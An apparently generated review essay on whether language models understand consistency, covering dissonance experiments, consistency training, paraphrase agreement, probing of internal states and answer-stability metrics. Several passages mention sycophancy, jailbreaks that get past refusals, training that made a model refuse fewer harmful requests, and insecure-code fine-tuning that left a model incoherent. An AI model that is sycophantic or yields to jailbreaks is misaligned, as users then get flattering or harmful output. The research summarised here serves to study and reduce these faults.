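Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that context shapes everything a model produces, including its response to being offered a choice. Trivial changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's output, and those effects don't require anything like a self. They also repeated the first of the two experiments, but in some runs the user supplied the essay and the model wrote nothing before giving its ratings. The ratings still moved towards the essay. Dissonance is supposed to come from one's own actions, so this result counts against dissonance as the explanation of the basic shift.

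It doesn't explain the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not test. *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) responds that the original team had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and presents new data that the team says invalidate their critics' evidence. An experiment could separate the explanations by pairing the offer of a free choice with an essay that the model did not write. If the offer enlarged the shift just as much, it would be working as a cue in the text, and its effect would not be evidence of a self.

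The pattern also doesn't appear in every experiment. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) ran three classic experiments on attitude change with people simulated by language models. The simplest version of these simulations showed no change in any condition.

The most important result for consistency is that the instruction failed. A model that bases its rating on its general knowledge of Putin, as the prompt asked, should give roughly the same rating in every chat. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essays instead, so they agreed with the essay within each chat but disagreed between chats. This shift doesn't look like the recognition of a contradiction, because a requested essay doesn't conflict with a low opinion of its subject. But people, who do have the concept of consistency, shift their opinions in the same way, so the experiment can't show that GPT-4o lacked the concept.

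### What each view predicts

The two views imply different predictions about where a model would fail. The predictions below are inferences from those views, since their defenders rarely state them as tests.

| | Recognition view | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|
| New forms of contradiction | A model with the concept handles them at once. A model without it fails outside the forms it has learned | Success spreads gradually as training covers more forms |
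| Familiar and unfamiliar content | Should make little difference to a model with the concept | Familiar content should be easier |
| The model's own contradictions | A model that avoids them for the right reason can also spot them | Avoiding and spotting are separate skills, and a model may have only one |

The most direct test of whether a model grasps consistency is whether what it learns transfers to new forms. Suppose a model learns from many examples to make its probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 1. If it understands why they should, it should also stop rating rain on Saturday as more likely than rain at the weekend, because both errors break the same requirement, that the answers could describe one possible world. Potash's models almost always obeyed the simple sum but broke the law of total probability more often, so they look more like systems that have learned separate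 rules. However, the law of total probability also takes more calculation, and a person who understood both rules could still do worse on it.

Results on familiar content are harder to interpret. "Rain in Leeds" and "rain in Velmoor", an invented town, can contradict "a dry day" in the same way, so a model that recognises the contradiction should do equally well with both. If it does much better with Leeds, it is probably drawing on what people write about real places. But people also reason better about familiar subjects, so a small difference would be weak evidence of this. The cricket example adds a complication because seeing the conflict requires knowledge of cricket as well as a grasp of consistency.

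On the third prediction, there is already some evidence that the two skills are separable. In 2023 tests by Bartsch and colleagues, GPT-4 was better at giving consistent answers than at recognising them, which is easier to explain on the pattern view. GPT-4 is now old, and this one result can't show how newer models produce consistent answers.

*Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, a forum post that sets out the sceptical case, compares a language model to a bag of small pictures cut from a world map. The model can join three or four pictures to answer a question, but it would never notice if they couldn't all fit into one map. Several people replied that humans often don't notice either. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours while relying on two contradictory assumptions about the value of food and industry. Another said that a person who had the same debate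 100 times, with their memory wiped after each one, would also look shallow to an opponent who remembered them all. A fair test of whether a model can recognise its inconsistencies therefore has to show it both of its conflicting answers.

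## Does consistency learned in one form carry over to others?

If a model can identify what makes answers conflict, learning to avoid one kind of contradiction should help it avoid others. Researchers can test this more directly with training than with prompting, because they can train a model on one form of consistency and then test it on one left out of the training. Most experiments test only new questions or new subjects, and only a few test a new kind of contradiction.

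### Learning to ignore a hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint. They first recorded the model's reasoning on questions with no hint. They then added a hint, such as a user's remark that answer B seemed right, and trained the model to reproduce its original reasoning. The method needs no answer key, because the model's own reply is the target. They gave a control model the same amount of extra training on its own replies to prompts without hints.

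The training used only one kind of hint, a user suggesting an answer. The researchers then tested eight other influences on new sets of questions. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the table instead shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Influence on the answer | Before training | Control | Trained to ignore suggestions |
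|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight new influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Learning to ignore suggestions cut the average effect of the other influences by 37%, compared with 12% for the control. It did not reduce the effect of the order of options. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because swapping two options adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

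Rewording a question adds no such text either, and the training didn't help there. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each of 600 questions, then measured how widely the model's answers scattered. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the rewordings that received answer i. Suppose a model answers ten wordings of the question about rain in Leeds. If it says "Yes" every time, the entropy is 0 bits. Nine "Yes" and one "No" give 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. Questions with more than two options can go higher.

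GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after. The control also scored 1.10, so the small rise probably came from the extra training in general. GPT-4 scored 0.76 without any of this training, so a lower figure was possible. Its result also suggests that the training may have failed to lower GPT-3.5's figure because GPT-3.5 was often guessing. GPT-3.5 got only about 63% of the test questions right even without hints, and a model that is guessing may give varying answers no matter how well it ignores suggestions.

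The model seems to have learned to disregard certain remarks more than to notice conflicts. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake. Variety in training also mattered, since training with a single phrasing of the suggestion instead of many reduced the average effect of the new influences by only 20%.

The method still works on later models. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on three sets of questions and testing on a fourth. They also tried training the model to match its internal activity, rather than its words, across the two prompts. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching words worked better against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

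In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against one of these problems helps with another. In Gemma 3 27B, matching words on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, and one way of matching internal activity on sycophancy also reduced jailbreaks. But on conversations in which a user keeps rejecting the model's work, training with any of the three ways of matching internal activity backfired, making the model's replies more frustrated in tone and leading it to refuse fewer harmful requests.

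This is transfer, but only between similar tasks, since in each case the model learns to respond as if some surrounding text weren't there. The training can also entrench faults, because it teaches the model to match its own existing behavior. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that it can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

### Learning to agree across wordings

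Other methods train directly on rewordings. A simple one penalises any difference between a model's answers to a question and to its paraphrase, but a model that answers "yes" to everything incurs no penalty. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a second penalty for wrong answers about medical images.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the same option is still right. The training used questions that one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, had answered reliably in some wordings but not in others before this training. The test compared accuracy on three wordings of each question. Choi reports the results on a logarithmic scale. Converting them back gives the average standard deviation in accuracy between wordings, in percentage points, where lower is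 better.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 → 16.2 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8 → 13.8 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.9 → 13.2 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Five of the six figures improved, although Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. The prompt alone might have produced some or all of the improvement, because the trained models were told to write and check a paraphrase, while the untrained ones received an ordinary prompt. The test questions also came from the same sources as the training questions and were reworded by the same two models, so the results provide little evidence about transfer.

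The best evidence of transfer between wordings comes from *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025). Its method puts each question into 4 to 15 templates. If more than half of the versions produce the same answer, that answer becomes the training target for all of them. Otherwise, the method skips the question. A second part of the method pulls low-confidence and minority answers towards the high-confidence ones.

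Qwen2.5 3B's chance of giving the same answer to two versions of a question rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, averaged over 11 datasets. Hejabi and colleagues then trained the model on one dataset and tested it on the others. Agreement rose in 64 of the 80 pairings, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 percentage points. Training on some templates also raised agreement on templates the model had not been trained on.

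The tasks ranged from choosing the end of a story to judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the model had learned something broader than a list of answers. But the tasks all involved the same form of consistency, and the researchers didn't test negations or probabilities. The model can also learn a mistake from the vote. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while the F1 score, which measures how well the answers match the correct labels, fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

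Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and is trained towards those that earn a higher reward. They asked a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for job and investment advice, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the user was male or female. The reward was higher when the replies to the two prompts had similar entropy. Entropy here measures how varied the symbols are within a single reply, not how much several replies differ from each other.

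The entropy gap between answers to men and women shrank from 0.21 to 0.03 on investment questions and from 0.06 to zero on job questions, but neither original gap was statistically significant. Answers with equal entropy can also give different advice. For example, "Buy shares and sell bonds" and "sell shares and buy bonds" use the same words, so they have the same entropy when capital letters are ignored. The researchers tested new questions but, as in training, varied only the user's sex.

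### Following one rule and breaking another

Consistency learned from logical rules can carry over to new subjects. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) penalised a model when its beliefs broke rules linking one fact to another. The model became more consistent about subjects not covered in that training, and also more accurate. This is what we would expect if the model had learned the rules, but the test used the same kind of rule as the training, so it doesn't show whether consistency carries over to other kinds.

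Tests of finished models offer indirect evidence on whether models that follow one consistency rule also follow others. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models on two requirements. Under the conjunction rule, two things happening together can't be more likely than either one alone, so rain and hail on Saturday can't be more likely than rain. The other test presented increasingly strong evidence. If a forecaster learns that clouds are gathering over Leeds, and then that the pressure is also falling, the estimated chance of rain shouldn't go down. The table shows how often the models failed these tests in English.

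| Model | Broke the conjunction rule | Moved the wrong way as evidence strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

In other languages the second figure reached as high as 47%, for Gemini in Japanese. The models also broke a third rule, that the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never violated the conjunction rule in English, but its probabilities for success and failure in everyday situations added up to only 92% on average. This error disappeared when the question stated the probability.

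A model with one general safeguard against contradictions probably wouldn't have such an uneven record. However, the tests aren't equally hard. Cho and Koshiyama point out that the conjunction rule takes one step, while the evidence test requires estimates to stay in order over four levels of evidence. An extra condition often lowers a probability a lot, but one more weak clue may raise it by only a point or two, so a little random variation can reverse the order. The conjunction rule is also famous. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often break it, so models' training data probably includes many explanations of the mistake.

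Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant improves consistency more easily on one-step rules than on rules with more steps. Their results fit that idea but don't establish it, because they ran these two tests only on models that had already been trained this way.

Larger models don't follow every consistency rule better than smaller ones. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared models of different sizes in three families. The larger models were often worse at giving a broad statement at least as much probability as a narrower one that implies it, and at following chains of such relations. According to the paper, this doesn't make them worse reasoners overall.

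### When narrow training makes a model contradict itself

Training can also damage consistency far outside the subject it covers. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow material, such as computer code with hidden security flaws. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each. The questions had high stakes or clear answers, so contradictions were harder to excuse as indifference or misreading. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the replies to each question into positions that no one could sincerely hold together.

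The researchers converted the entropy of these groups into an effective number of positions, which is 1 for a model that always takes the same position and 2 for a model that splits evenly between two. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code scored about 2.4. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original model took the same position every time.

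Graham and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the framing of 20 factual questions, for example by adding a tip or a threat. The insecure-code version didn't keep to one position on any of them. But most of the variation in its answers appeared even when the framing stayed the same, so this result largely repeats the earlier finding about repeat consistency. It therefore adds little evidence that a general sense of consistency was damaged.

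Lost ability explains part of the inconsistency. The version trained on insecure code fell from 94% to 78% on school mathematics. But versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics kept their mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the original model.

A simpler explanation is that the model has both old and new habits, and chance determines which ones shape a reply. Mixing the slanted economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary material restored consistency to its normal level, although none of that material was designed to teach consistency. The researchers ran few such trials. Adding written reasoning to the narrow training material also helped, but didn't fully restore consistency.

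### Shared skills, weak training and harder tests

Consistency can partly carry over from one test to another without a concept of consistency if both tests use the same skill, such as handling negation. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) used only sentences with "did not" to identify a part of a model's internal activity that tracks whether a statement is negated. For other wordings, such as "never" and "failed to", swapping that activity between sentences changed the answers as predicted at least 98.3% of the time. If training strengthened a shared mechanism for negation, a model could improve on many kinds of question at once. The same model might still give a higher probability to rain on Saturday than to rain that weekend, a mistake that doesn't involve negation.

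Failed transfer is just as hard to interpret, because some training doesn't improve even the kind of consistency it targets. Hejabi and colleagues compared their method with an older one that trains the model's response to each wording on its responses to all the others. The older method slightly lowered average agreement on the datasets it trained on. If a method like that also fails to improve consistency under negation, we can't infer from the failure what the model could learn.

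Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, also tends to teach facts in a rigid form. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared models that had learned statements through fine-tuning with models that could read the same statements in the prompt. The models that could read the statements did better on reversed relations and much better on simple syllogisms. A model can therefore fail to make an inference after fine-tuning even though it is able to make it. Adding the model's own inferences to the training material improved the results further.

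Another limitation is that the three methods for rewordings and recommendations used models with only 1 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model might generalise where these did not. Training GPT-3.5 to ignore suggestions is the clearest test of transfer to a different form, but GPT-3.5 is an old model and the training had little to do with paraphrases.

None of these studies ran the test described in the previous section, training a model on probabilities that sum to 1 and then checking whether it also respects entailment. A convincing test would need a large current model, questions of similar difficulty about unfamiliar subjects, and a control model trained equally on the same subjects but not on consistency. In 2024, Chua and colleagues suggested a step in that direction, training models to reason consistently across questions that depend on the same fact.

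## Is there a stable picture of the world behind the answers?

Suppose a model correctly says that York is north of Leeds, but in another chat gives driving directions that would put York to the south. The model may have no stable information about where the two cities are, so its answer depends on the prompt. Or it may store the right map in its weights but sometimes fail to use it, in which case the content is stable and only its expression varies. An intermediate possibility is that the model has several partial maps and uses different ones for different tasks.

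If a model has a stable picture of the world, its contradictions are failures to retrieve it, and better prompts or more reasoning could remove many of them. Otherwise, an instruction to be consistent gives the model no underlying view to match. A stable picture wouldn't prove that the model understands what a contradiction is, since a list of birth years is also stable, but it would weaken the claim that the model only strings together plausible sentences.

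### Mistakes that reappear

Consistent correct answers are weak evidence that a model has a stable picture of the world. It could learn "York is north of Leeds" and "Leeds is south of York" as two unrelated sentences, and its answers would agree only because both are true.

Matching wrong answers are better evidence of a stable picture than matching correct ones. Suppose a model gives the wrong founding year for a company under two wordings of the question, and there are 20 equally plausible wrong years. If the two errors are independent, they match one time in 20. If both come from a single wrong year stored in the model, they always match. A match is therefore 20 times as likely if there is one stored year. Two correct answers would match in either case, so they don't help distinguish the two explanations.

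In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein applied this idea to GPT-4o in 2025. GPT-4o made the same mistakes when the researchers changed a prompt's wording or language, but the results often conflicted when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single world model, meaning one internal picture that it uses to answer every question.

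A model with a single wrong picture of the world, in which York lies south of Leeds, would give wrong latitudes and wrong driving directions that agreed with each other. GPT-4o's pattern looks more like several pictures, each fairly stable and tied to a kind of task. But the pattern doesn't rule out a single picture, because a different task often needs extra steps, and a mistake in one of them can change the answer even if the stored fact is the same.

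The 20-to-1 figure also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, but some are far more common than others. In the test on Colombian law described earlier, different models usually picked the same wrong option, although they share no weights. A model that repeats a popular misconception may have learned it separately in several forms. A stricter test would check whether a model matches its own errors more often than another model's.

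### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

The best evidence for stable content comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wanted to know whether a wrong answer means that the model hasn't stored the fact or that it can't retrieve it. To check whether a fact was stored, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the key name or date appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. Next they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

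GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, but only 11% or 12% with it.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if it passed all four questions. Like the all-versions-correct scores described earlier, the second standard is hard to meet even for a model that makes only a few scattered errors.

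But the failures followed a pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Most models were also worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, except when they could choose the answer from a list. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had been unable to recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning mainly helped models to guess, it should have helped more with the missing facts.

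Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical comparisons. They compared only the overall distribution of scores under each wording, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that paraphrases change answers.

Other researchers have found knowledge that a model rarely or never expresses. *Same Question, Different Answers* treats a right answer to at least one paraphrase as a sign of latent knowledge, though not of reliability. *Inside-Out* (2025) pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. In three open models, rankings based on internal signals showed on average 40% more knowledge than the models' outputs did. For some questions, the internal ranking was perfect, but the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples.

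### What a probe can find

Findings of this kind depend on reading a model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Researchers can do this with a probe, a small program they train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the sentence the model has just read is true. They train the probe on examples with known labels and test it on others.

The main evidence against stable content also comes from probes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple, plainly worded statements.

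The researchers then added typos, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character who puts his verbs last. The less a statement resembled ordinary text, the worse the probes did, even on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the drop wasn't just due to testing probes on kinds of text they hadn't been trained on. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were, if anything, more fragile.

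These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed internal record of what is true. But they fit better with the results of Calderon and colleagues than they first seem to. A model can recognize that a garbled sentence is false only if it works out what the sentence says and has stored the relevant fact, and either step could fail. Most of the models tested were also much smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

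A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The model's internal state preserves much of the text it has just read, so a probe may compute something from that state that the model never computes. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the relevant activity and check whether the answers change as predicted. The experiment on "did not" and "never" in the previous section did this for negation, but most probing studies don't.

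### Probabilities recovered from embeddings

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for probabilities inside Gemma 2 9B that were more coherent than the ones it writes. They used 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5, and paired each with its opposite, such as the chance of rolling anything else. On 480 further pairs, the sum of the two written probabilities, which should be 1, was off by an average of 0.137.

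For each question, the researchers took the model's embedding, which here means the numbers in its final layer at the last token. They trained a second network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it. They also required that flipping the sign of the first number, z, should turn the embedding of a question into that of its opposite. Leaving out a scaling factor, they converted z into a probability with

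P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

A z of 0.85 gives a probability of 0.70, and −0.85 gives 0.30, so if the two questions in a pair produce opposite values of z, their probabilities sum to 1. On the new questions, the sum of each pair's recovered probabilities differed from 1 by an average of only 0.038.

The method pushes the two values of z to be opposites, so it supplies much of the coherence itself, and the result doesn't show that Gemma has coherent opinions and garbles them when it writes. Plain arithmetic made the probabilities just as coherent. When Zhu and colleagues divided each written probability by the sum of its pair, which would turn 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.54 and 0.46, the average miss fell to 0.002. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the written ones. Their mean squared error was 0.101, against 0.093 for the written ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

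The embeddings contain some information about the odds. The second network's output had a correlation of 0.73 with the true probabilities, the same as the written answers, although the network was never given a true probability. A simple probe trained directly on the true probabilities was almost perfect on the training questions but useless on new ones, where its correlation with the truth was −0.13. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether altering z changes what the model writes, and left that for later work.

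### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

A story can contradict itself without containing any false statement about the real world. In one pair of stories that psychologists have used to study reading, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. She has never worried about her diet in one version, and has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the other. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, gave 25 such pairs to six open models and compared the models' internal states with the coherence ratings the models gave when asked. The table shows how often each method correctly distinguished the incoherent stories from the coherent ones, where guessing would be right half the time.

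| Model | Probe at the key sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own coherence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The first and last columns suggest that the models register the conflict but don't report it. Asking for a true-or-false verdict instead of a rating didn't help. The last two models, which reason before answering, did no better than the others. In their reasoning, they sometimes treated harmless details as contradictions, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

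The comparison gives the probe an advantage, though. The researchers trained it on labelled stories and applied it to the one sentence where the conflict would appear, while the model had to find that sentence and give its rating after the story ended. Compared with the probe applied at the end of the story, the ratings were 5 to 11 points worse for four models and better for the other two.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. A third version of each story adds a passage that explains the conflict away. In Mary's story, Joan overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, so Mary's cheeseburger order is no longer a contradiction. Probes separated this version from the incoherent one only 41% to 64% of the time. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models' internal states may track how unexpected an event is more than whether it contradicts anything.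 If that were the whole explanation, the probes should have easily separated the explained version from the plain coherent one, where the cheeseburger is no surprise, but they did so only 43% to 54% of the time. There were too few stories for this control to settle the question.

The probes did better when an event clashed with its setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than when a character acted against type, as Mary does. Human readers spent about the same time on the key sentence in both kinds of story. General knowledge is enough for a model to identify rain in the desert as odd, whereas Mary's diet is mentioned only in the story. So the signal seems to depend partly on what usually happens in the world, and less on a picture the model has built of this story.

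### The same meaning in different forms

A separate line of research treats consistency as a test of meaning. In 1892 the philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone could understand both phrases without knowing this, and might then say different things about the two without being irrational.

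In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) turned this into a test of GPT-3.5. The model first had to paraphrase or translate a question itself, so inconsistent answers couldn't be blamed on a failure to recognise that the two versions meant the same. It then answered both versions. Answers in two languages counted as agreeing if they named the same thing, as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German do.

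GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent even on simple facts. On questions about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, its answers to a question and to a paraphrase of that question agreed only 61.5% of the time. Its answers to the identical question agreed 88.9% of the time, so random sampling explains only part of the inconsistency. In nearly all the conflicts it named two different athletes, often ones who had won other medals in the same race. It seems to have stored roughly the right group of people, with the wording of the question affecting which of them it named.

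Differences in accuracy don't account for this either. If a model is right 80% of the time with one wording and 60% with another, its answers to the two can still agree up to 80% of the time. In these tests of simple facts, GPT-3.5's agreement was always well below the limit set by its accuracy. GPT-4o's mistakes were more consistent in the later study by Wolfram and Schein, which may reflect progress, but the two experiments used different questions and measures.

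Under the definition in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025), a model must give consistent answers to prompts with the same meaning and also distinguish between prompts that express different intentions. The second requirement rules out a model that answers "Yes" to everything.

Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, tested something broader than agreement between two wordings. If a model correctly answers that mountains are tall, they asked, does it know what a mountain is? For each question in a test of common sense, they collected simple background facts about the same concepts and turned them into yes-or-no questions. Small models tended to say "yes" to everything, so the researchers added an equal share of false links. The background score for a question was

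(share of true links accepted + share of false links rejected) / 2.

A model counted as conceptually consistent if this score predicted whether it would answer the main question correctly. Ten models with up to 66 billion parameters were moderately consistent by this standard. Larger models were generally more consistent, although the two largest tied.

The rise in scores with model size may partly reflect the larger models' higher accuracy. Sahu and colleagues measured the predictions by average precision, which gives even random predictions a score about equal to the model's accuracy. A larger model that answers more questions correctly will therefore score higher even if its background knowledge predicts nothing. The models tested are also far behind current ones, so the test is now more useful than its original results.

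### Plausible relations and unlikely ones

If a model reasoned from one stable picture of the world, its answers about unlikely events should be as consistent with each other as its answers about ordinary ones. In *Flip It and Reverse It*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Smith (2026) tested four models on six kinds of everyday decision. Smith changed the order of the options and, separately, swapped the premise with the conclusion the model had chosen. Depending on the model, 46% to 66% of cases stayed consistent under both changes.

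In all four models, consistency rose steadily with the rated likelihood of the relation between premise and choice. The small open models improved significantly only when the relation was rated likely or very likely, and they treated plausible relations much like impossible ones. Smith attributes this to training on text, in which common relations appear far more often than rare ones. The result resembles what Calderon and colleagues found for obscure facts and fits the pattern view's prediction that familiar content is easier.

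But swapping a premise and a conclusion doesn't always preserve meaning. Heavy rain makes a wet pavement very likely, but a wet pavement makes heavy rain only somewhat likely, because a street cleaner may have wet it. Where a relation is weak, a careful reasoner might fail this test without contradicting themselves. Weak relations also make the options closer in probability, so a small change in the prompt can change the answer. Either effect would lower consistency for unlikely relations even if the model's picture of the world were perfectly stable.

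### Stable answers are more often right

Whatever lies behind the answers, their stability is useful to know about. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that answers which don't change when a neutral sentence on the same topic precedes the question are more likely to be correct. A sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, began with a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They sampled each model 30 times with the original prompts and 30 times with the altered ones, then calculated

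C3 = 1 − D(P, P′),

where P is the distribution of answers to the original question, P′ is the distribution with the added sentences, and D is a distance between 0 and 1. Suppose a model says "Yes" to rain in Leeds 90% of the time, and 60% of the time after a neutral remark. If D is simply the difference between the two shares, C3 is 0.7.

The main experiment covered 16 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. The other columns show how well three alternatives did the same job.

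| Benchmark | C3 | Agreement across repeats | Agreement across paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
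| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 performed best on every benchmark, though its lead over repeating the question was often small. The models' stated confidence was nearly useless, so a user who can't check an answer would learn more by asking again with an irrelevant sentence before the question than by asking the model how sure it is.

The result for school statistics was probably weak because the models gave the same wrong answer to many of the questions with or without the added sentence. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by average accuracy and average stability, and called those with low accuracy and high stability "biased". They called questions "brittle" when the models were usually right but their answers changed easily. HumanEval had many brittle questions, and the researchers suspect that the models had memorised some of its problems.

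C3 measures whether the distribution of answers changes, not whether the answers agree. A model that says "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, with or without the added sentence, gets a perfect score of 1 even though it contradicts itself in half of all pairs of chats.

Wu and colleagues suggest that stability reveals a model's internal sense of what it knows, but differences in how familiar the questions are from training would produce the same figures. A question that resembles thousands of training passages will tend to get a stable, correct answer, and a rare one will tend to get an unstable, wrong answer. Even a table of memorised answers, with random guesses for anything not in it, would show a strong link between stability and correctness.

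Errors are no easier to interpret. A student who firmly believes that heavier objects fall faster will give the same wrong answer in every context, and may be reasoning coherently from a mistaken picture of the world. C3 would group that student with a model that has memorised a popular mistake. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask about consequences the student has never considered, such as what happens when a light stone is tied to a heavy one, and check whether the mistakes fit together.
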